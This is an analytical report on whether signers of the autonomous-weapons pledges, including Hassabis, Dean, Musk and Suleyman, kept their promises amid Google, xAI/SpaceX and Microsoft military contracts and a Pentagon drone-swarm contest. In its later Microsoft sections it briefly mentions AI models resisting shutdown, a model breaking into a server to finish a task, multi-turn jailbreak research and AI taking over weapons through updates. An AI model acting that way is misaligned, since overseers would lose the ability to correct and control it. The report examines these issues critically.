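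The clause on safety filters weakens this reply. The power company gives the arms factory the same electricity as everyone else, but Google has agreed to adapt its product when the Pentagon asks. Many requests would be harmless. For example, a filter meant to stop terrorists might block an army medic who asks how to treat nerve-gas poisoning. But if the Pentagon asked Google to remove a filter that stopped Gemini from choosing targets for an autonomous weapon, anyone who knowingly did that work would be helping to develop the weapon, even on the narrow reading. Google has already agreed to make such changes if the use is lawful, and outsiders would probably never hear of the request.

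Another reply is that signers can do more good inside Google than outside it. Turner answers with "What steering?", since those who stayed did not obtain a single binding restriction. His evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because nobody outside the negotiations knows what Google would have signed without Hassabis. Turner himself allows that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse. However, OpenAI's leaders appear to have obtained better terms from the Pentagon, though they are not known to have signed the 2018 pledge. That makes it harder to believe that the pledge's signers had much influence on Google's contract.

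Even if they did have influence, that would justify staying, but it wouldn't show that they had kept the pledge. The signers promised not to support certain weapons, and they made no exception for support that gives them a say in how others use those weapons. Anyone who relies on this reply should instead take Turner's option and explain why the pledge no longer binds them.

The drone contest is the best evidence in Google's favour. If the ethics review did lead to the withdrawal, Google still turns down some weapons work, even without a written rule against it. Turner accepts that the review may have affected Google's decision, but he objects that it worked because the contest had a stated purpose. Under an agreement for any lawful use, the Pentagon doesn't have to submit each new use of Gemini to Google, so the reviewers may have nothing to review.

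Turner has therefore not proved that everyone who stays is breaking the pledge. His argument succeeds if "support" includes equipping a buyer who may well build the weapons and whom the supplier cannot restrain. That is a natural reading of the word, but not the only one. His request for an explanation is justified on either reading, because people who made a public promise are best placed to say what they meant by it.

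### Hassabis, Legg and Dean since the contract

Neither Hassabis nor Legg is known to have given such an explanation or commented publicly on the contract. What little is known of Hassabis's part comes from Turner, who had drafted a 25-page proposal before the signing. It contained contract language and a plan for an internal review body, and a yearly report to Google's AI staff would have had to list any decision to overrule that body. Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, but they never gave him an assessment. This shows that Hassabis was willing to have alternatives examined, but not what he advised Pichai to do.

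Dean was more outspoken before the contract. He wrote publicly against using AI for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and in March he signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner wanted him to threaten to resign if Google signed, and guesses from the contract's terms that he did not.

In August Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Dean left Google to start a company. There is no public evidence that the contract had anything to do with either move. Turner praised Dean for honouring the pledge by leaving, but acknowledged that nothing public gives the contract as the reason. The pledge has no end date, so it still applies to Hassabis in his new posts and to Dean at his new company.

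### The July letter and the known uses of Gemini

Google's contract does not violate the July letter, whether or not it violates the 2018 pledge. The letter asked governments for a ban, which they have not enacted. The contract does show the effect of having no ban, because the only limit Google can enforce is that use be "lawful", and the law permits the weapons the signers feared.

FLI responded to the contract by turning to lawmakers again. Its representative Hamza Chaudhry told Axios that he was pressing Congress for more openness about AI companies' dealings with the Pentagon and for better testing of systems before armed forces use them. Another group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, arguing that a person with less than five seconds to decide may simply approve whatever the machine suggests. The rule would give "meaningful human control"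 one measurable requirement, which the July letter lacked.

Little is known about what the Pentagon has actually done with Gemini. Its staff have used the model on unclassified systems through GenAI.mil. No public evidence shows that anyone has used Gemini to select a target or control a weapon. The Google DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said models like Gemini are still too slow and too large to run on something like a drone.

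Gemini could also analyse intelligence in a data centre, rather than on board a weapon, and pass a list of targets to officers or other machines. The Decoder reports that the current version of Maven, now sold by Palantir, has helped select targets in the Iran conflict with support from Anthropic's Claude. Gemini could do similar work, but Claude's role is not evidence that Gemini has done so.

The same caution applies to Google's contract with Israel, known as Project Nimbus. Breese describes training materials, leaked in 2022, indicating that Google's tools for detecting faces and tracking objects were available to Israel's defence ministry. Google says the project is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military work. The leak came more than a year before Google released Gemini, so the materials contain no information about how any army uses Gemini.

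## Military work at xAI and SpaceX

Google left the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest on 11 February 2026. Five days later, Manson reported in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* that two of Elon Musk's companies, SpaceX and xAI, were among the handful of competitors. Musk had signed the July letter and the 2018 pledge, and one of the research grants he funded in 2015 was for keeping AI-driven weapons under meaningful human control. He also has far more say over SpaceX than Hassabis had over Google. Semafor reports that SpaceX's share sale would leave him with 85 per cent of the votes, so he can't say that a parent company overruled him.

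### Rockets, satellites and Grok

SpaceX was a defence contractor long before it owned an AI company. In its stock-market filing, SpaceX calls itself "the primary launch provider for the U.S. government", according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). In 2025 it flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the programme that puts American military and spy satellites into orbit. It also sells Starshield, a satellite service for governments. The US government accounts for about a fifth of SpaceX's business.

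Nothing in that business conflicts with what Musk signed. A rocket carrying a spy satellite does not select or attack targets. On the broadest reading of "support", the 2018 pledge might cover a satellite link that carries orders to a lethal autonomous weapon, but that reading would also cover the manufacturer of the weapon's radio.

xAI came to defence work in July 2025, when the Pentagon gave it one of the four AI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The four companies were to help develop "AI workflows for key national security missions", according to Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. In December xAI said it had contracts to put its Grok chatbot on government sites for military and civilian staff. By February 2026 it was advertising for engineers with active "secret" or "top secret" clearances and promising to complete the hiring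 process within a week.

xAI also accepted any lawful use in 2026, before Google did. It has not published the wording, so outsiders cannot check whether it kept any limit on autonomous weapons or any means of noticing such a use. If it kept neither, Alex Turner's argument about Google DeepMind applies to Musk with fewer complications. Turner had to argue that researchers who stay at a company support what their employer sells. Musk runs the company that sells Grok.

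### A contest for swarm software

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys technology from commercial companies, announced the contest on 13 January 2026 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). DAWG is part of Special Operations Command and continues an earlier effort to buy thousands of expendable drones. DIU's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) offers up to $100 million in total and anticipates several awards, so a single award may be much smaller.

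The organisers want to solve a shortage of drone operators. Flying a drone usually takes at least one trained operator, and Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) notes that American commanders can't spare troops to fly drones one at a time, the way Ukrainian units do. Earlier Navy trials of robot groups used about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres, or drones following a choreographed routine. The new software, which DIU calls an orchestrator, would let one person without special training direct a mixed group of air, ground and sea vehicles.

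An officer gives an order by voice, text or touch. The software turns it into machine-readable commands, works out what each vehicle should do, and changes the plan as the vehicles report what they find. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) gives two sample orders from DIU's guidance to companies, one for five craft to take up a formation and another for the vehicles to hold position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". According to NextGen Defense, entrants supply only software, which has to run on the Pentagon's existing vehicles with little modification and keep working without GPS or a cloud connection.

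The contest has five phases. A company must complete each one to enter the next, and none can join after the start. The first phase is limited to software development, and live vehicles come later. According to the Pentagon's description, quoted by Manson, the later stages cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and ultimately "launch to termination".

The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* takes that last phrase to mean that the contest ends with engaging targets, but the phrase could also mean a whole mission, from take-off to the end of the flight. For an expendable drone that explodes on its target, the two meanings are the same.

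### The entry from SpaceX and xAI

DIU announced the contest openly and invited applications, but it did not publish the names of the companies it selected. Several reports called the contest secret, including DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge*. Applications closed on 25 January, so SpaceX and xAI presumably applied at least a week before Musk announced their merger.

Manson's sources expected engineers and managers from the two companies to work together on the entire project. OpenAI's role was much narrower. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected would use OpenAI's technology only to translate commanders' speech into digital instructions, not to fly the swarm, integrate weapons or decide on targets.

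The contest was supposed to last six months, but it was apparently unfinished after ten. In a statement of 19 November, carried in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the Pentagon said that officials had "advanced" the programme and would publish the results when the contest was over. It named no competitors. SpaceX and xAI did not answer Manson's questions in February. Outsiders know what task Musk's companies took on, but not what they submitted, how many phases they completed or whether they are still competing.

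### Who picks the target

The July letter defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention. Whether a swarm from this contest fits that definition depends mainly on how general the spoken order is. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group when the contest began, wanted commanders to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language. A commander could order a swarm to "destroy the truck at the crossroads", which names the target, or to "let no vehicles reach the bridge", which leaves the software to decide which vehicles to attack.

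Defence officials told Manson that the Pentagon should limit generative AI to translating orders and not let it control what the drones do. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds because some orders don't specify the targets. Translating the truck order is close to clerical work, but the bridge order contains no list of targets, so some part of the system must supply one. Giving that task to a program other than the language model would reduce the danger of an invented answer, but it would not put a person back in charge of choosing the targets.

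The sample order about Line Bravo is harder to classify because it doesn't specify what the vehicles should do when a threat crosses. If they call the operator, a person still decides whether to attack. If they attack on their own, the operator has chosen only the line, and the software chooses the targets by determining who counts as a threat.

Whether the drones in a separate Pentagon test in January 2026 were an autonomous weapon depends on who chose the targets. In a video of the test, a leader drone and three expendable ones struck three simulated tanks within seconds. The narrator said that "the leader drone will identify what needs to be hit", which would make the group an autonomous weapon. But Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. By that account, the group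 was not an autonomous weapon. Both statements could be true if the leader only had to find the tanks that the operator had already chosen.

The table shows how the July letter and the 2018 pledge apply to five possible swarms. The pledge column shows only whether each swarm is a lethal autonomous weapon, meaning that no person makes the final decision to kill.

| What the operator decides | What the software decides | Ban proposed in the July letter | Lethal autonomous weapon under the 2018 pledge |
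|---|---|---|---|
| Each target and each strike | Routes, formation and timing | Outside | No |
| The targets, before losing contact with the swarm | How to reach and hit those targets | Probably outside, like a cruise missile | No, because a person authorised the killing |
| An area and a type of enemy | Which people or crewed vehicles to attack | Inside | Yes |
| A line to defend against attackers | Who counts as a threat | Probably outside, because it is defensive | Yes |
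| An enemy area in which to hunt unmanned vehicles | Which vehicles to attack | Inside | No, because nobody would die |

DIU's announcement does not include a requirement that a person approve each strike. Donovan said the human, "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why. Understanding is less than control, because an operator may understand that a swarm is about to attack the wrong truck and have no way to stop it.

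The guidance requires software that can "function effectively under intermittent connectivity", because an enemy may jam the radio link. It also tells companies to show operators when they have lost contact, "preventing false assumptions of control". This is sensible, since an officer who wrongly believes that a swarm can be recalled will take worse risks. But losing contact also affects whether a swarm meets the July letter's undefined standard of "meaningful human control". On the narrower reading of the ban, a commander must be able to recall a weapon that chooses its own targets, which is impossible once the link is lost. A swarm that kept choosing new targets after losing contact would fall under the ban on either reading, but one that attacked only the targets it already had, or came home, would not.

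Approval can also become a formality if one person supervises many drones. If an operator directs 30 drones, each finds a target every two minutes, and the operator does nothing but approve strikes, there are four seconds for each decision (120 ÷ 30). That is less than the five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed. With five drones, there would be 24 seconds. The contest aims to reduce the number of operators per drone, which would leave less time for each decision unless the software requested approval less often, and that would require it to make more decisions itself.

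### Musk's promise of 2018

Competing did not put Musk in breach of the July letter, which only asked governments for a ban.

The 2018 pledge is stricter because its signers promised not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. Musk could break that promise before any drone flew, even if his companies lost the contest. Whether he did depends on whether SpaceX and xAI were developing software for such weapons.

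They were very probably developing software for weapons. Michael Dodd, then DIU's acting deputy director, said that the winning technology would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness" of the Pentagon's vehicles. Manson infers that the drones will serve offensive purposes, which is likely, though defensive weapons are lethal too. The later phases are better evidence because they refer to targets. Neither Dodd's remark nor the list of phases shows who would choose the targets.

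Musk's companies could have competed without breaking the pledge by limiting their software to targets a person had chosen, even when the radio link failed. The published requirements seem to allow such a design, but Musk has not said that the entry had this limit. He would have had less to explain if his companies had taken a narrower role like OpenAI's, because OpenAI's technology was to have no part in targeting. SpaceX and xAI took on the parts of the project where the limit matters.

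The word "support" in the pledge is a bigger problem for Musk. The orchestrator has to work on any vehicle, so the Pentagon could later put a winning program on an armed drone and give it broad orders, whatever its makers intended. On a broad reading of "support", handing over such a program without a binding restriction is hard to reconcile with the pledge, because the Pentagon's policy permits autonomous weapons. On the narrowest reading, the public evidence isn't enough to show that he broke the pledge.

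### The charge of reversal

Tangermann wrote in *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms* that Musk was looking to develop killer drones after years of opposing them. The trade site DroneXL described this as "a sharp philosophical U turn" and expected critics to call it hypocrisy.

Tangermann and DroneXL both overstate part of their case. Tangermann describes the 2017 letter to the United Nations as a call for a ban, but the letter does not call for one. DroneXL attributes a warning about Pandora's box to the 2015 letter, though it comes from the 2017 letter, and says Musk treated autonomous weapons in 2015 as "a moral red line". The July 2015 signers mainly argued that an arms race would spread cheap weapons to warlords and terrorists, and the moral objection to letting a machine take a life came in 2018.

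Tangermann also suggests that the money had become too attractive to refuse, but he gives no evidence, and the prize is small for SpaceX. Even the full $100 million would be about 1.5 per cent of the $6.6 billion in adjusted profit that Semafor reports for the company last year. DIU promised that companies that perform well would move straight into follow-on contracts, which could be worth far more, but this doesn't show why Musk entered.

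The charge holds without these additions. Musk warned in 2015 against starting an arms race in autonomous weapons and promised in 2018 not to take part in one. In 2026 his companies competed to write software that could run such weapons. Tangermann quotes the 2018 promise, which is the strongest basis for the charge. Manson mentions only the 2015 letter, which did not commit Musk to any restraint.

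### The case for competing

Musk's defenders could first point out that a rival entered the same contest. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic submitted a proposal while negotiating with the Pentagon over its own restrictions. Anthropic evidently believed it could work on swarm control and still refuse to power fully autonomous weapons. If that was reasonable, entering the contest does not by itself amount to building such weapons. Unlike Musk, however, Anthropic's leaders are not known to have signed the 2018 pledge.

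The more common argument is that if foreign armies are building autonomous swarms, the race that the July signers wanted to prevent has started, and an American company that stays out only weakens its own side. Drones are spreading fast. Ukraine sent more than a million to its front line in 2025, according to Defense One. But its units fly them one at a time with a person at the controls, and the July letter excludes remotely piloted drones. The figure is evidence of a race in drones, but only weak evidence of a race in weapons that choose their own targets.

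Musk's absence probably would have made a difference. DIU expects to make several awards, so another strong competitor need not displace anyone and may give the Pentagon one more working system. The 2018 pledge also contains no exception for weapons that others were already building.

The other main defence is that a person still gives the order. NextGen Defense reports that a swarm must operate within "clearly defined constraints" set by its operator, and an officer kept well informed by software could make fewer mistakes than many hurried pilots. Swarms can also protect against attack, for example by other drones. These are good reasons to think that a well-designed orchestrator could be safer than what armies use now. But they answer the charge of breaking the pledge only if the operator's order specifies whom the swarm may kill, which a constraint such as "stay north of the river" doesn't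 do.

### What Musk has said since

Musk is not known to have made any of these arguments, or to have explained how his companies' entry in the contest fits with the letters he had signed. In his February 2026 statement on the merger, he mentioned rockets, satellite internet and a "free speech platform", but not weapons. Walsh, Russell and Tegmark, who organised the letters, are not known to have commented on the entry either.

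Seven months later, in September 2026, Musk was reportedly still warning that it would be terrible if AI could control military systems and launch nuclear weapons. The source, 凤凰网's *马斯克严厉警告：AI要是控制军事系统并发射核弹就糟了* (2026), is weak. It is a user-uploaded article on a Chinese news site, and it gives neither the date nor the place of the event. According to the article, someone there objected that most military systems are not connected to the internet, and Musk replied that they still receive regular software updates, which could give an AI a way in.

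This is consistent with his companies' work on swarms. He was worried about an AI that takes control of weapons against everyone's wishes, whereas the July signers feared people who would use autonomous weapons as intended. But his point about updates applies to drones as well as missiles. If one program directs a whole fleet, a single bad update could affect every vehicle in it.

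## Mustafa Suleyman and military customers at Microsoft

Musk controls the companies that sell his technology to the Pentagon. Mustafa Suleyman signed the same letters and the 2018 pledge, but he is an executive at Microsoft, which sold software to armed forces long before he joined. Divisions other than his hold Microsoft's military contracts, so it is unclear how responsible he is, as a signer, for his employer's business.

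### From DeepMind to Microsoft AI

Suleyman left DeepMind for a policy job at Google at the end of 2019, and left Google in January 2022. That year he founded Inflection AI with Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher, and the investor Reid Hoffman. Inflection's main product was Pi, a chatbot for friendly conversation. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's staff. It put Suleyman in charge of Microsoft AI, a new organisation set up to do research and run consumer products such as the Copilot assistant (Microsoft, 2024). He joined Microsoft's senior leadership team and reports to Satya Nadella, the chief executive.

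His job has changed since then. Microsoft's deal with OpenAI initially barred it from pursuing human-level AI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train, according to Fortune (2025). Those limits were gone by November 2025, when Suleyman announced a superintelligence team that he would lead. In March 2026, Nadella and Suleyman told staff in *Announcing Copilot leadership update* that another executive, Jacob Andreou, would take over Copilot and Suleyman would concentrate on building models. GeekWire called this a narrowing of his role. Suleyman told staff it would let him "focus all my energy" on superintelligence. He was still chief executive of Microsoft AI at the start of December, according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026).

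Suleyman therefore decides how Microsoft designs and trains its own models. He does not run Azure, the cloud business that rents computing power to governments, or the teams that sell to them. He also does not set the company's general rules on responsible AI. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a single standard for models, platforms and applications, and Natasha Crampton's office is responsible for it.

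Suleyman's work is not completely separate from Microsoft's military business. He told staff that his models would "help improve all our products across the company". If Microsoft sold one of those models to an army through Azure, he would be the person who had it built. It is not known whether any military customer uses one.

### Cloud contracts and the soldiers' headset

In October 2018, four months after Google published its weapons pledge, Microsoft's president Brad Smith wrote that the company would keep selling technology to the US military and, as a supplier, would argue about how it should be used. A year later Microsoft won a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, which Google had stopped bidding for. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021, after Amazon sued, and in December 2022 split a successor worth up to $9 billion among Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle.

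These contracts cover storage, computing and software for the whole department, so their value is a poor measure of how much of the work involves AI. Microsoft provided a clearer example of AI work in May 2024, when it put GPT-4 on an isolated network for American intelligence agencies. OpenAI, not Suleyman's staff, developed that model.

In November 2018 the US Army awarded Microsoft a contract worth about $480 million to adapt its HoloLens goggles for soldiers. The headset overlays maps, night vision and a rifle's aim on the wearer's view. In February 2019 some employees asked Microsoft to cancel the contract, saying they had not agreed to build weapons. Nadella refused, saying that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies elect to protect their freedom. In 2021 the Army agreed to spend up to $21.9 billion over ten years. Soldiers who tested the goggles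 then reported headaches, eyestrain and nausea, and Congress cut the money for buying them. In February 2025 Microsoft and the defence company Anduril announced that Anduril would take over production.

The July letter and the 2018 pledge both permit the headset, because the soldier picks the target and pulls the trigger. Google's weapons pledge would probably have excluded it, because the headset shows a soldier where a rifle is pointing, which directly facilitates injury. Microsoft never made a promise like Google's, and the headset project was more than five years old when Suleyman joined the company.

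### Israel's defence ministry and the protest of April 2025

The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen steeply after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, which it could check against its own targeting systems.

On 4 April, Ibtihal Aboussad, a Microsoft software engineer, interrupted Suleyman's speech at the company's fiftieth-anniversary event in Redmond. She walked towards the stage, accused him of profiting from war and said Microsoft was selling "AI weapons" to Israel's military. Suleyman thanked her for her protest and said he heard her. Microsoft dismissed her within days. Reporters had found that Microsoft provided cloud services that supported intelligence work, so "AI weapons" is an overstatement, though such intelligence can help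 an army choose whom to bomb.

Microsoft announced on 15 May that a first review had found no evidence to date that anyone had used Azure or the company's AI to target or harm people in Gaza. Microsoft and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft also acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, which left a large gap in the review.

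The Guardian, working with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported on 6 August that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, had kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure servers in Europe since 2022. Some of the unit's members told the reporters that the recordings had helped them prepare air strikes. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Later that month, protesters occupied the office of Smith, who oversaw the company's response.

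Smith announced on 25 September that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled the subscriptions concerned, citing its rule against mass surveillance of civilians. The decision had narrow limits:

- It covered specified services to one unit, and Microsoft's other work for Israel's military continued.
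- The reviewers used Microsoft's own business records and did not read the customer's data, so they could not establish what the recordings contained or whether they had led to any strike.
- According to the Guardian's sources, Unit 8200 had already begun moving the data to another provider.

Even so, Microsoft withdrew a service from a military customer because of how the customer was using it. Google accepted in its 2026 contract that it could not veto the Pentagon's lawful decisions.

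None of this work falls under the July letter or the 2018 pledge, because the software stored and transcribed calls rather than attacking anyone, and people decided what to do with the results. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the document attached to the January letter, comes closer to covering it. It lists as an open question how the right to privacy should limit what AI systems extract from phone lines.

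### The brief for Anthropic and the agreement of 2026

When Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March 2026, Microsoft filed a brief supporting its request for a temporary halt to the supply-chain designation. Microsoft had its own interest in the case because it had built Anthropic's technology into products it sold to the Pentagon (Microsoft, 2026). The Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude but applied the designation to contractors immediately. Contractors would have had to find every Anthropic component in their products right away, then remove it or ask for a waiver.

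*Microsoft's Anthropic Brief Is About More Than AI* (Posner, 2026) credits Microsoft and others with arguing that the government may not label a company a threat for raising concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons. Microsoft did object to using such a severe measure in a contract dispute, but most of its argument concerns cost and disruption.

Microsoft also states in the brief that governments should not use AI for mass surveillance of their own citizens, and that no machine should be able to start a war without a human decision. The second limit is far weaker than the ban proposed in the July letter, because it does not cover a drone that hunts and kills people by itself during an existing war. Both limits are opinions in a court filing and do not bind the Pentagon as a contract would.

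Microsoft was also among the eight companies the Pentagon named on 1 May. The wording of its agreement is not public, but it probably includes the "any lawful use" term Hegseth's memo required. If so, the limits in the brief would restrict the Pentagon no more than the law already does.

### What Suleyman has said since 2023

Suleyman set out his views most fully in *The Coming Wave*, his September 2023 book with Michael Bhaskar. Its main subject is "containment", the ability to monitor, limit and, if necessary, shut down a technology. He argues that useful technologies have almost always spread, so containing AI looks impossible, but that societies must do it anyway, through measures such as audits, treaties and control of the chip supply. He discusses drones and robotic guns as technologies that make violence cheap and give small groups powers that only states used to have. Signers of the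 July 2015 letter had made the same prediction about warlords and terrorists.

Since joining Microsoft, Suleyman has written mostly about AI that escapes control, and much less about people using it as a weapon. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, which he wrote to introduce his new team, describes very advanced systems that serve people, tend to specialise in particular problems and stay "within limits". He contrasts these with an unbounded, highly autonomous system.

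In September 2026 Microsoft turned the idea into a draft code of conduct for its own models. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the draft runs to 37 pages and will guide development from 2027. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that a model must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure. The last rule is meant for systems that do something dangerous to finish a task, so a model that broke into a server to do its work would have failed even if the work was good.

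KIRO 7's *Microsoft's new 'Humanist AI' rules ban weapons, demand human control* (2026) reports that the draft also bars the models from helping to build weapons. KIRO 7 paraphrases the rule rather than quoting it, so its scope is unclear. AI companies' rules on weapons often cover only those that could kill large numbers of people, such as biological weapons. If the rule covers all weapons, it goes further than anything Suleyman signed, and a contract giving the Pentagon any lawful use of his models would conflict with it. If it covers only weapons of mass destruction, the models could still help to design an armed drone. Either way, the code does not apply to the OpenAI and Anthropic models that Microsoft resells.

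Suleyman's warnings grew stronger that autumn. He told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that AI companies should coordinate, by which he meant "disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". He would not say whether Microsoft was joining a safety pact. In November he called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability. Abhijith M B (2026), in *Really, really nervous*, pointed out that Microsoft was still racing towards the frontier. At the end of the month Suleyman said of advanced AI, "if we can't align it we should not build it".

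That is a stricter standard than the January letter, whose signers asked nobody to hold back. It is also hard to reconcile with his March message to staff, in which he wrote that everything followed from building frontier models "at scale, pushing the boundaries of what's possible". The draft code could resolve the conflict, since Microsoft accepts in it that safety may mean "compromising on ultimate generality, autonomy, or capability". Outsiders could test this if Microsoft publicly said it had delayed or dropped a model for that reason.

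Suleyman is not known to have explained how Microsoft's military work fits with the 2018 pledge.

### Safety research at Inflection and Microsoft AI

In July 2023, Inflection and six other companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, and Inflection published a safety policy that autumn. It is not known to have produced a body of research on the problems listed in the document attached to the January letter. Inflection had only about 70 employees and Suleyman led it for only two years, but the letter's advice also applied to new companies.

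Microsoft AI has published much more about how it wants its models to behave than about how to make them behave that way. "Never resist shutdown" is a requirement, and *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the attachment to the January letter, calls for research on how to build a learning system that reliably meets it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* includes a case study on the safeguards for Microsoft AI's image generators, which is useful product testing but not research on control. Meanwhile, Suleyman's models have become more capable. TechRadar reports that he launched seven in 2026, including MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI's first reasoning model.

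Other parts of Microsoft have done more. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets capability thresholds for five kinds of severe risk, two of which, advanced autonomy and loss of control, were central to the January attachment. Its security staff released a free tool in 2024 that finds flaws in AI systems by attacking them, and published research on how a user can get around a model's restrictions over several turns of conversation. In 2023 Microsoft joined Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in backing a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. This work counts in Microsoft's favour, but most of it began before Suleyman arrived or took place outside his organisation.

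*The Coming Wave* sets a more exact standard than the January letter. In it, Suleyman proposed a law requiring frontier companies to spend at least 20 per cent of their research and development budgets on safety and to report their main findings to a government group. Microsoft AI has not published the share it spends, so outsiders cannot tell whether Suleyman, its chief executive, meets his own standard. On the fairer reading of the January letter, there is too little evidence to say that he has expanded safety research as his models have improved. Microsoft is also missing from FLI's index, one of the few outside checks.

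### How far a signer answers for an employer

The 2018 pledge has no exception for an employer's work, but signers can't reasonably be held responsible for everything their employers sell. Thousands of people signed it, and many work for universities or companies with some military business. If employment alone counted as support, an engineer on Microsoft's video games would break the pledge whenever Microsoft sold Azure services for work the pledge rules out. Whether a signer broke the pledge should depend on what they could decide and what they helped to make.

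| Signer's position | Example | Power over the contract | Part in the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder who runs the company | Musk at SpaceX | Can refuse it | Decides what the company builds |
| Executive in charge of the product sold | Hassabis and Gemini, until August 2026 | Can object, but the parent company decides | Directs its development |
| Executive in another division | Suleyman and Azure's work for Israel | No known authority | None known |

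A founder in Musk's position can't blame anyone else for a contract. An executive like Hassabis can truthfully say that someone else signed it, but the product is still his work. He can refuse to adapt the product for a forbidden use. If the buyer accepts no limits, he has to explain why improving the product does not count as support.

Suleyman bears much less responsibility for the Israeli contracts. The storage project began two years before he joined, it ran on a service he did not manage, and Smith announced the decision to cut it. But as a member of the senior leadership team, he can raise objections that an ordinary engineer cannot, though the public doesn't know whether he did. He also chose Microsoft in 2024, when its defence business was well known, whereas the founders of DeepMind were already at their parent company when its policy changed. A signer who takes a job at a defence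 contractor has good reason to ask beforehand what it sells and what it would refuse to sell.

Those facts justify asking Suleyman to explain himself, but not accusing him of breaking his word, because none of Microsoft's known military work involves a lethal autonomous weapon. The classified agreement of 2026 could change that judgment. If Microsoft offers Suleyman's models under it for any lawful use, he will be in the same position as Hassabis when Google sold Gemini on those terms, and he could no longer say that the product belongs to another division.
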